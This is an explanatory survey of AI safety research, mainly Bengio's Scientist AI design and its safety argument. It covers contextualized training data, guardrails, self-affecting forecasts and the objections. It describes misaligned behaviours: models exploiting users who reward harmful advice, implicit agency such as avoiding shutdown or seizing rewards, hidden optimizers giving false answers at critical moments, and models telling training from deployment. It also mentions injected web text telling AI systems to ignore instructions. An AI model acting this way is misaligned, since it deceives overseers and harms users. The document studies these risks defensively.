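Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually protected against that behaviour, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out the behaviour, so they could not be compared. In a test on flattery, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often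 failed to bring out emergent misalignment before training, possibly because the original models refused harmful requests.

The unwanted behaviour can also return. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You write insecure code" after training could still bring out broad misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that even unrelated prompts can do this, and that inoculation can make the wanted behaviour harder to learn. The paper reduced both problems by inoculating most examples while repeating a small set of clean ones under varied ordinary prompts.

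### Have scale and better data done more?

Srivastava and colleagues' own results support the view that scale matters more than causal methods. Their standard reward model scored 53.8% with 2 billion parameters and 81.2% with 9 billion, a gain of 27.5 points. Crome added 16.9 points to the smaller model and 6.6 to the larger one. GPT-5.2 also handled different wordings of maths problems far more consistently than a smaller model trained with AIR.

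But GPT-5.2 was much less consistent than that model on safety, and scale can make some problems worse. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on feedback from simulated users. Half of these users rewarded answers that encouraged harmful choices or echoed their politics. Larger models exploited such users less when playing a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72).

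Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details such as the model's role and whether it had to infer from users' writing which of them would reward bad advice. Larger models may be better at noticing such cues. The models were small by current standards and the users were simulated, so the study does not predict how frontier models behave. It is still good evidence that larger models are not always safer.

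Causal methods can complement efforts to improve training data, because causal reasoning can help developers decide which data to collect. Crome, for example, creates new training pairs. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, assigning prompts at random raised the basic model's accuracy on mismatched prompts by 5.1 points, and adding the adversarial component raised it by another 3.7. When the training data included no mismatched prompts, that component slightly lowered accuracy.

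## How Scientist AI is meant to work

The methods described so far try to correct language models that have learned from human text and human approval. Yoshua Bengio proposes instead to train a system, called Scientist AI, that would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented the idea without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned it into definitions and requirements. By late 2026 the system was still under construction.

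### Goals that nobody specified

A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote. People write to persuade, to sell and to protect themselves, so a model that continues their text well also reproduces behaviour that serves those ends. A prompt can lead the model to imitate a particular kind of writer, including goals that the prompt never mentions, which might include avoiding being shut down.

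Training on human feedback then rewards answers that people approve of, even if they approve because the answers flatter them. In the extreme case, an agent that understands where its rewards come from might take control of them. Bengio and colleagues compare such an agent to a bear that a trainer rewards with fish, and that can take the fish for itself once it is strong enough.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the common result "implicit agency": goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may be unable to detect. Better imitation would not remove it, because even a perfect text predictor predicts what people would write, whether or not it is true. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) involves the same difficulty.

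### Three parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however intelligent they are.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio et al. argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to cause the disasters they fear. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only affordance would be reporting probabilities. Removing one of the three should be enough in principle, but they restrict both goals and affordances for extra safety.

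The Scientist AI proposal defines goals broadly. Under its definition, a spam filter trained to treat missed spam as twice as bad as other errors has a goal, while one trained only to give accurate probabilities does not. Restricting the system's goals matters more than restricting its actions, because even a system that only reports probabilities can affect the world through people who act on its answers.

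### From causal graphs to Scientist AI

The design draws on three lines of Bengio's earlier research, including the work on causal mechanisms that he reviewed with Schölkopf and others in 2021. The theories in the 2025 design are causal graphs in which each statement has only a few direct causes. Bengio and colleagues cite that earlier work as a reason to expect such theories to work better under distribution shift.

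The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast intuition (System 1) from slow, step-by-step reasoning (System 2), and Bengio had applied the distinction to neural networks. A network's immediate answer resembles intuition, and the 2025 design adds a slower process that generates explanations and uses them to improve the answer.

The third is Bayesian inference over causal graphs. Each graph's score is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior, which is the probability of each graph given the data, but there are far too many graphs to list.

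A group including Bengio introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) in 2021. A GFlowNet builds a graph in steps, for example by adding one arrow at a time, instead of listing every possible graph. Training adjusts the probability of each step until the network produces each finished graph with probability proportional to its score. The name comes from picturing probability as water flowing through the partly built graphs, with the same amount entering and leaving each one.

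Suppose that three graphs fit the data on a new drug, and that they differ on how often it causes a serious side effect.

| Graph | Score | Share of samples from a perfect GFlowNet | Predicted chance of the side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 1% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 10% |

A system that kept only the best graph would report a 1% risk. Averaging over the samples gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 16.6%. The main safety argument for the Bayesian approach is that a plausible theory that predicts harm still raises the risk estimate, even if another theory fits better.

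GFlowNets have generated causal graphs in roughly the right proportions, but only for short theories in narrow domains. They can also miss good theories that never come up during training. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter.

In the 2025 design, a world model would generate theories, and a second network, the inference machine, would train on synthetic data produced with those theories to learn to answer questions. The motivation was that describing how something works can be much easier than working out the consequences. For example, the rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large network, which can train on games generated from the rules.

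The 2026 paper keeps the posterior as the target, the preference for short causal explanations, the statements in natural language and the two speeds of reasoning. It no longer includes a separate world model that writes out theories to train a second network, or the 2025 plan for a network that designs scientific experiments. Causal models remain in the mathematics as the hypotheses that the posterior averages over. GFlowNets appear only in the references, and developers could use any training objective minimized only by the posterior.

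Bengio still wants Scientist AI to have an explicit world model. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit organization, to build the system. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives a full causal world model as the eventual aim. The system would express parts of that model in readable form when it explained its answers.

### One claim, from source to answer

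Suppose several sources report that a new drug lowers blood pressure. The first stage, contextualization, rewrites these reports as statements that are true whether or not the drug works.

| Source | Record in the training data |
|---|---|
| Press release | On 3 March, the manufacturer claimed that the drug lowers blood pressure |
| News article | On 4 March, a newspaper reported that the drug lowers blood pressure |
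| Journal article | In June, researchers at a hospital concluded that the drug lowers blood pressure |
| Blood pressure monitor | Patient 12's systolic pressure was 148 at 9:00 on 4 May |

Only the monitor's reading enters the data as a plain fact. Bengio and colleagues reserve that form for direct measurements, outputs of executed programs, and proven statements. Everything else, including the conclusions of scientific papers, becomes a record of who said what. If a web page contains text telling AI systems to ignore their instructions, the data records that somebody wrote those words, so the system should not treat them as an instruction.

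"The drug lowers blood pressure" is now a latent statement, meaning that its truth is a hidden variable the system must infer. To see how the inference should work, suppose the claim had a 20% chance of being true before anyone reported on it. The manufacturer would make the claim 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it did not. The hospital would reach its conclusion 80% of the time if the drug worked and 10% if it did not. Given whether the drug works, the two reports are independent, and the newspaper copies every press release. The odds that the drug works are then:

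(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.1) = 3, which is a probability of 75%

The newspaper adds no evidence for the claim, and neither would a thousand websites that copied the press release. But each copy would make a model trained to continue text more likely to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. If those claims were contextualized, a model trained on them would learn about the people who made them, but wouldn't necessarily treat the claims as true.

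The Predictor is the neural network that estimates such probabilities. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability of y given x and the training data. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its only objective is to estimate this posterior. An honest answer can still be wrong, for example if the manufacturer secretly paid for the hospital's study and nothing in the data reveals it. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions. Its training would start from random weights instead of an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

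A second model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might help with a question. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's pressure will fall by at least 10 points within a month of starting the drug. The Predictor's immediate answer is 70%. The Explainer then suggests considering whether the drug works at all. The Predictor gives that a probability of 75%, and puts the chance of such a fall at 60% if the drug works and 20% if it does not:

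0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

The two routes disagree, so at least one of the Predictor's numbers is wrong. Training penalizes such inconsistencies, so a well-trained Predictor should give the same answer by both routes. When the system answers a hard question, it can average over several sets of statements from the Explainer and show those statements to the user as an explanation.

Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. Otherwise, the explanations used in training might attribute each report only to its author's habits, and the Predictor would get little training in estimating whether claims are true. The Explainer does not need to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to someone who offers proofs to a reliable checker. A misleading argument should have little effect if the Predictor gives its steps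 low probabilities.

Because the latent statements are sentences, people can read them, unlike the unnamed variables that causal representation learning (CRL) recovers. But the Predictor might still use "the drug lowers blood pressure" to represent something else, such as experts believing that it does. Bengio and colleagues expect the sentence to take on its ordinary meaning because it has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims from many sources. They present this as an assumption that developers should test.

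The next stage is the guardrail. Designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, such as a serious injury from the wrong medication. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of that event if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. It blocks the answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, raises the event's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a chosen threshold α.

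Suppose α is 1 and the chance of injury is 1% without the answer. If releasing the answer would raise the chance to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70 and the guardrail releases it. If the chance would rise to 3%, the log-odds rise by 1.12 and the guardrail blocks the answer. The same kind of check could apply to an action proposed by another AI system. The check assumes that doing nothing is safe, so a system that advises on overdoses, for instance, would need a different fallback.

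The scaffold is the ordinary program code around the Predictor. It sends questions to the Predictor, applies the guardrail and determines what gets released. Any goals are supposed to be in this code, where people can inspect them. The scaffold may run an AI agent, so the whole system can be agentic although the Predictor is not.

A user could also turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an expert would do next and then doing it. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore suggest that a public version should answer only factual questions and refuse questions about how agents would behave.

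### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose the system forecasts whether pharmacies will run out of the drug. If it announces a high probability, patients will stock up and make a shortage more likely. Let the actual probability of a shortage be 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is the announced probability.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability |
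|---|---|
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% |

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. If the answer is 20%, it is accurate as long as it stays secret, but publishing it raises the chance of a shortage to 32%. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead had the Predictor take the effect of publication into account. A consistent forecast is one that remains correct after its release:

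q = 0.2 + 0.6q, so 0.4q = 0.2 and q = 0.5

To calculate this, the Predictor has to treat its published forecast as an intervention. Observing a forecast of 90% would normally be evidence that stocks were already low, because forecasters respond to signs of low stock. But setting the forecast to 90% cannot change how full the shelves were yesterday. The question must therefore include do(forecast = q), which can change the probabilities of future events but not of past ones. The Predictor could learn this from examples that use the do notation and from small artificial cases where forecasts affect outcomes.

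Some forecasting questions have more than one consistent answer. Suppose a bank run becomes 90% likely if the forecast puts its probability at 50% or more, and 10% likely if the forecast is lower. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both consistent. Both are equally accurate, so a predictor with a hidden preference could choose the future it wanted without making an error. The design gives this choice to the scaffold, which must use a written rule, such as choosing the forecast that leads to less harm.

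There may also be no consistent answer. Suppose any forecast above 50% prompts officials to act, which cuts the risk to 10%, while any other forecast leaves it at 80%. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest mismatch, which is 50%, although the actual risk would be 80%.

### Training without regard to consequences

In deployment, the guardrail is supposed to take account of consequences, but training must never reward a predictor for what its deployed answers bring about. This requirement, called consequence invariance, rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results. It also rules out less obvious feedback, such as keeping whichever saved version of the Predictor makes the fewest errors after release. A version could have the fewest errors because its answers made events more predictable, for example by causing the shortages it forecast.

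The Predictor may still learn to predict harm, including harm from its own answers. Developers may also add later events as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a future training run.

Bengio and colleagues define the requirement mathematically by rearranging possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% that the marker will step right, that forecast becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them.

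Left and right are mirror images here, so an invariant predictor that forecasts a step to the right with 70% probability at position 3 must forecast it with 30% probability at position −3. It can't steer the marker towards position 5 from both places, because that would require a forecast above 50% at each. It could still steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image, with forecasts of 30% at position 3 and 70% at position −3. The requirement therefore removes only preferences that break a symmetry between possible futures.

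They prove that the exact posterior has this property. A network with random weights almost certainly lacks it, so they require the property only of the training process and objective. Their safety theorem is then meant to bound the chance that such training produces a dangerous Predictor.

Another requirement is that every future variable must have the same mechanism as some past variable. If the Predictor learns from patients in 2024 how the drug affects the kidneys, it must use the same mechanism for patients in 2027. This is stricter than the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which allows a few mechanisms to change. The Predictor would have to treat an apparent change, such as a new version of the drug, as a different input to an old mechanism.

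Shared mechanisms allow the training objective to be split in two. One part would fit explanations to past data, and the other would use those explanations to make forecasts but could not change them. The Predictor's beliefs about how the world works would then not depend on the consequences of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this arrangement meets their mathematical definition.

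### What had been built by late 2026

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It lists requirements for a contextualization algorithm but does not give a complete one. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, LawZero is building the system in steps and testing each component at increasing scale. They describe accurately answering questions of the form "what would happen if you answered q?" as an open problem. In November 2026, Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as being built.

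In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also proposed a faster plan, which is to fine-tune an existing language model to explain and estimate the risks of another system's actions. This guardrail would be easier to build, but it would start from a model trained to imitate people. A successful test would support using explanations and probabilities in guardrails, but would not show that training from scratch produces a Predictor without goals.

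The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 examined a possible danger in current models, not a component of Scientist AI. It used Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off some of a model's activations, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, and the models often answered perfectly. Developers sometimes switch off activations during training, so a model might be able to use this ability to tell training from ordinary use.

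*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), an outside test that comes closer to the design, checked whether seven language models already have the consistency that Scientist AI training is meant to produce. Each model received a short set of records, such as the past accuracy of several sources. In separate conversations, it gave a direct probability for a claim and the probabilities needed to calculate that probability through a latent variable. In the blood pressure example, the direct answer of 70% and the calculated answer of 50% differ by 0.85 in log-odds.

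The average gap was 0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. It was 0.26 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Averaging over different wordings of a question would remove some of these gaps, but Potash found that part of the inconsistency in both Gemini and Haiku persisted across wordings. Nearly all the models' answers passed a consistency check on questions about do(x), but those questions came with a complete table of counts, so the models didn't have to infer anything from text.

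Within each model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, so developers could use the gap to find unreliable answers without knowing the truth. But consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by an average of 0.34 in log-odds, four times its average gap. Haiku was less consistent than Gemini but more accurate, with an average error of 0.50 compared with 0.73.

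None of these models had received Scientist AI training, so their scores are a baseline for the Predictor to beat. The Predictor's largest improvements may not be in consistency on short, self-contained problems, since the best existing models are already nearly consistent on them. The test did not cover contextualized training data, forecasts that affect their own outcome, or whether a model's answers serve a hidden goal.

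## The safety argument for Scientist AI and the objections to it

Training should bring the Predictor, Scientist AI's network for estimating probabilities, closer to the exact Bayesian posterior. No real network will match the posterior exactly, so the Predictor's safety depends on what kinds of error remain. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that these errors are very unlikely to combine in a way that causes serious harm. They prove an upper bound on the probability of training a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers that nobody has measured, so the strength of the argument depends on the reasons for thinking those numbers are small.

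### Three premises

The designers name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the risk of H too much. The Predictor could therefore cause H only by repeatedly underestimating the danger, in ways that fit together. The argument covers only harms that need many such errors or extremely large ones. It would not apply if a single false assurance could lead operators to start a disastrous reactor test.

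Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. If seriously harming 100 healthy users took 100 manipulative replies to each, the Predictor would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to illustrate the scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

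Independence would be unrealistic because a network does not store a separate answer to every question. The single misconception that flattery is harmless might lead a Predictor to pass all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors had this misconception, close to 1% could be dangerous.

The next premise is that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. Suppose that a Predictor's errors are spread at random over a billion questions, and that 10,000 of those questions matter for H. On average, only 0.001% of the total squared error will fall on the questions that matter, and a Predictor whose errors are heavily concentrated on them is exponentially rare. Bengio and colleagues warn that this geometric reasoning weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can change a great deal without changing its loss.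 A misconception about flattery might be one such error if few training questions depended on it.

The last premise is that training does not concentrate on the dangerous Predictors. Because of consequence invariance, training contains no signal that points towards H. Training does favour other properties, such as consistency, and some of these could happen to be more common among dangerous Predictors, but the premise assumes that any such correlation is limited.

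### The bound

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. For example, if H has a probability of 0.1% with the system that never answers and the chosen amount is 1, a Predictor is dangerous if it raises the probability above about 0.27%.

To state the theorem, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among networks with random starting weights. C_bad is the most that training multiplies the dangerous share within any band. At every step of training:

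Probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The following numbers are invented.

| Loss band | Dangerous share among random networks | Dangerous share after training | Training runs that end in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 4 million | 90% |
| Higher loss | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 10% |

Here R_shell is one in a billion. Training multiplies the dangerous share by 500 in the lower band and by 1,000 in the higher one, so C_bad is 1,000 and the bound is one in a million. The actual probability, averaged over the two bands, is about one in 3 million. The proof is this averaging step for any number of bands.

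If training multiplied the dangerous share by a factor of 100 million, the same R_shell would give a bound of 10%, which is too high to be reassuring. With a factor of a billion, the bound would be 100% and would rule nothing out.

The bound also applies to each training step separately. If developers saved 1,000 versions of the Predictor, the chance that at least one was dangerous could be up to 1,000 times the bound.

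### What the theorem assumes and excludes

The theorem follows from simple algebra if C_bad exists and is finite. It does not show that C_bad or R_shell is small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to estimate at low loss because a network with random weights almost never predicts well.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. It also describes the result more accurately, as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

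Experiments on goal misgeneralization give some reason to doubt that C_bad is small. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained from different random starting points learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin, although the reward never favoured this. Training can therefore make an unintended trait very common without directly rewarding it. But the CoinRun agents lost no reward in training by ignoring the coin, whereas a dangerous Predictor would have to give inaccurate answers about safety. Bengio and colleagues require training to include enough questions about safety for such errors to raise the loss. The protection this gives depends on how closely the training questions resemble the ones that matter in deployment.

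For readers who doubt the premise about C_bad, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This does not establish how safe the system is before then. It also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be good enough, which checking answers one at a time does not guarantee. Suppose that 50 answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.1. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would release them all. If their effects add up, the probability of H would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. Developers would need a risk budget for the whole deployment, and the paper leaves its design to future work.

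Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor
- honest, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computation
- agentic systems built on top of the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact
- adversarial questions, and training data that someone has chosen in order to steer the posterior

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so if the training data contain no hint of a hazard, even a perfect Predictor will miss it and still count as safe under the theorem. Finally, people have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition will do here, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it.

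### Earlier bounds for an ideal predictor

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) addresses some of what the 2026 theorem leaves out. It assumes that a guardrail can calculate the exact posterior and examines how far the guardrail's risk estimate could be from the true risk.

Their bounds rely on a fact about Bayesian updating. Misleading data can lower the probability of the true theory, but seldom by much. The chance that this probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory starts at 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its probability never falls below 0.5%.

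A cautious guardrail can therefore consider every theory with a probability of at least 0.5% and act on the most pessimistic one. In the earlier drug example, averaging over three causal graphs gave a 16.6% risk of a serious side effect. The cautious guardrail would instead use the most pessimistic graph, which had a probability of 30% and predicted a 50% risk. If further data reduced that graph's probability to below 0.5%, the risk estimate would fall to 10%, the next highest prediction.

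*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* also proves a weaker bound that uses all the theories:

Chance of harm ≤ the largest value of (theory's probability × harm it predicts) / (δ × starting probability of the true theory)

For the drug, the largest value in the numerator is 30% × 50% = 15%. Dividing by 0.5% gives 3,000%, so this bound would be useless until the data had made the harmful theories much less probable.

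Nobody knows the starting probability of the true theory, and a lower value makes both bounds more cautious. The bounds also require the true theory to be on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, treats this requirement and the need for a countable list of theories as the main mathematical problems still to solve. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio reports simulations that agreed with the theoretical results, but only in toy settings where exact calculation was possible.

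The earlier bounds concern the gap between an ideal posterior and the world, while the 2026 theorem concerns the gap between a trained network and the posterior. A full guarantee would have to cover both gaps, but the 2026 paper does not combine the two results.

### Learning causes without acting

A system that never acts may seem unable to learn how the world works, because observation alone often cannot determine which of two variables causes the other. Reinforcement learning, which Bengio wants to avoid, lets an agent test its causal beliefs by experiment.

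However, the Predictor can learn from experiments it does not run. Its training data would include records of medical studies, scientific measurements and people's interventions. Bengio and colleagues also allow only causal models in which no cause comes later than its effect. The data and this constraint will settle many causal questions, but not those that nobody has tested.

On such questions, Scientist AI should remain uncertain. In the example of the painted X-rays, the two causal graphs predicted 34% and 80% positive cases, so a Predictor that assigned them equal probability should report 57%. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the system would average over the two theories in this way and have no drive to find out which is right.

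People could still run the experiment and add the result to a later training set. The code around the Predictor could also search databases or use other tools. Bengio and colleagues would let a learned component choose those tools only if training rewarded it for improving predictions and never for its effects on the world. The objection is therefore mainly that an agent that chooses its own experiments may learn faster than a system that waits for people to run them.

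### Truth, opinion and the ELK theorem

Most of the training data would be records of what people said. The Predictor could learn to explain these records with facts, such as a drug lowering blood pressure, or with opinions, such as doctors believing that it does. If it relied mostly on opinions, it might never learn to estimate the facts.

Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor explanations based on facts over those based on opinions, because facts usually cause the opinions. One fact can explain reports by many people in different countries and languages, whereas an explanation based on opinions has to account for each group separately. This argument is persuasive where people can check a claim independently, but weaker where they share a mistake, because a single popular belief can also explain thousands of reports. The paper treats this preference for facts as an assumption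 to test, and it does not guarantee that the system would converge on the truth about moral claims.

The same difficulty appears in work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Friedl and colleagues proved that training on feedback may produce a system that predicts its evaluator's opinions instead of honestly reporting its own beliefs. They say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, citing the 2025 design. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and the 2026 safety paper, which does not discuss the theorem.

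The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about training. The ELK theorem covers training that does not favor one system over another when both do equally well on the training distributions. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only best solution is the posterior on every question the Predictor can receive. Under such an objective, a Predictor that answered questions about facts with people's opinions would have a higher loss, so training would disfavor it.

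This requirement assumes that much of the ELK problem has been solved, and developers still have to show that they can meet it. Where nobody knows the truth, they can check only whether the Predictor's answers fit the records, the prior and the rules of probability. A Predictor that took "this code is safe" to mean "reviewers would call this code safe" might pass these checks if the reviewers were right in every case that anyone could check. Something else, such as a preference for simpler explanations, would have to lead the Predictor to the ordinary meaning.

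Friedl and colleagues also point out that their theorem is about systems that give a single answer, whereas the Predictor gives probabilities. Established scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting honest probabilities, but only if the forecasts are scored against the true outcome. If training treated approval by the engineer who missed 70% of certain bugs as the truth, the best-scoring answer for code with such a bug would be a 70% chance that it is correct, even if the system was sure that it wasn't.

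Contextualization, which turns claims into records of who said what, does help here. The data would record that the engineer approved the code, so 70% would be the right answer to a question about approval, and whether the code is correct would be a separate question. This is an advantage over ordinary training on human labels, though it does not guarantee that the Predictor will answer the two questions differently.

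Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved ELK, but they argue that safety does not require a full solution because a hidden belief is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors. But a Predictor that confuses truth with expert opinion would underestimate every danger that experts overlook. That single confusion could produce thousands of coordinated errors, and a network could naturally learn it from human records. This is probably the hardest case for the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare.

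### A hidden optimizer

Training might also produce a network that internally pursues a goal that nobody rewarded. The online post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that consequentialists, meaning systems that choose their outputs for their results, are more general than collections of rules of thumb, so the best predictor of the data is likely to be one. A commenter replied that developers usually make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, which doesn't require asking a confined agent to forecast.

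The reply shows that training does not have to start with an agent, but it does not rule out training that produces one. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that neither end of the training process is agentic, because a random network lacks coherent goals and the exact posterior has no preferences about the future. The risk lies in between, where a network might be capable but not yet accurate enough.

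Bengio and colleagues say that a hidden optimizer could either let its reasoning appear in the system's explanations, where people might notice it, or hide its reasoning and give false answers at critical moments. False answers would raise the loss, and a false conclusion would also have to be consistent with the probabilities of the statements used to support it. Dangerous optimizers should therefore be rare among low-loss Predictors.

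This reply is stronger against an optimizer that lies often than against one that rarely lies. A Predictor that gave inaccurate answers only in situations that were very rare in training could still have a low loss. The safety argument would then depend on the claim that training is unlikely to find such a network. The Predictor's lack of memory between questions should make a long plan harder to carry out, but copies of the same network could still make compatible choices without communicating.

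The posterior could also contain a theory in which a malicious agent produced the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting such an agent is different from being one. If the evidence supported the theory, an honest Predictor would output a higher risk of harm, and the guardrail would block more actions.

### Predicting its own influence

A forecast that ignores its own effects can be wrong about the real world, as in the pharmacy example. This objection applies to the 2025 proposal, but the 2026 design avoids it by treating the published answer as an intervention.

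The new design has to predict the effects of its own answers, and before deployment it can learn about these only from other forecasts and small artificial cases. If millions of people trusted the system, it might influence them in ways no earlier forecaster did, which would be a distribution shift.

These mistakes could make forecasts inaccurate. They could also make the guardrail unsafe, because it has to predict the effects of releasing an answer. The guardrail's safety therefore depends on solving a problem that Fornasiere and colleagues describe as open.

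### Keeping pace with agents

Companies and their customers want systems that act, so a predictor may seem a poor substitute for an agent. In the May 2026 interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), Wiblin asked whether the approach was more compatible with agency than people had realized. Bengio agreed and said he could have communicated this better. He had focused on predictors without hidden goals because they could soon serve as guardrails for existing agents. The next step would be to build an agent on the same principles.

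To build an agent, developers could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. Bengio believes that a modified version of the mathematics would give this agent similar guarantees. The published theorem does not cover such agents, and LawZero describes them as current research.

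The extension is difficult because searching for good actions can also find the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of a million possible plans are harmful, and that the Predictor wrongly approves one in 1,000 of those, so ten harmful plans pass. If one of them achieved the user's goal better than any safe plan, an agent looking for the most effective approved plan would choose a harmful one. This could happen even if the Predictor's errors were uncoordinated, because the search would select the most effective of the wrongly approved plans.

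Bengio also suggests using one model as both agent and guardrail, to remove the incentive for either to outwit the other. But the guardrail would then miss whatever the agent misses.

Even without these extensions, someone else could turn a predictor into an agent by adding the necessary code. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that no theorem about training can rule this out.

Bengio thinks Scientist AI might eventually reason better than current models, because a system that recovers causes should generalize better to new situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably have invested in the method if it improved performance. Bengio replied that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their own methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. The companies' lack of interest is weak evidence either way. A stronger reason for doubt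 is that methods for finding invariant relations have mostly failed to beat ordinary training on image benchmarks, although Scientist AI would use a very different method.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for the Predictor, because errors about harm make it both less accurate and less safe, but it does not follow for the whole system. A guardrail that blocked every answer would add no risk but would be useless. Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding more answers when the Predictor may be inaccurate. If a guardrail monitored an agent much more capable than itself, it might have to block many harmless actions that it did not understand.

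Scientist AI could also arrive too late. According to Wiblin, a version as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars, while existing models keep improving quickly. Bengio accepts that success is not guaranteed, but argues that the stakes justify trying several approaches. A guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model could be ready sooner, though it would lack the mathematical guarantees.

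### Tests that could prove the argument wrong

Bengio and colleagues propose ways to test the main assumptions.

| Assumption | Proposed test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | Compare "X is true" with "someone said X", and check paraphrases, translations and contradictions | Answers about facts follow what people say |
| Facts explain the data better than opinions | Inspect the statements that the system uses in its explanations | Most explanations rely on opinions |
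| Dangerous Predictors are rare at each level of loss (small R_shell) | Search for dangerous behaviour among networks with similar losses | The search finds many dangerous networks |
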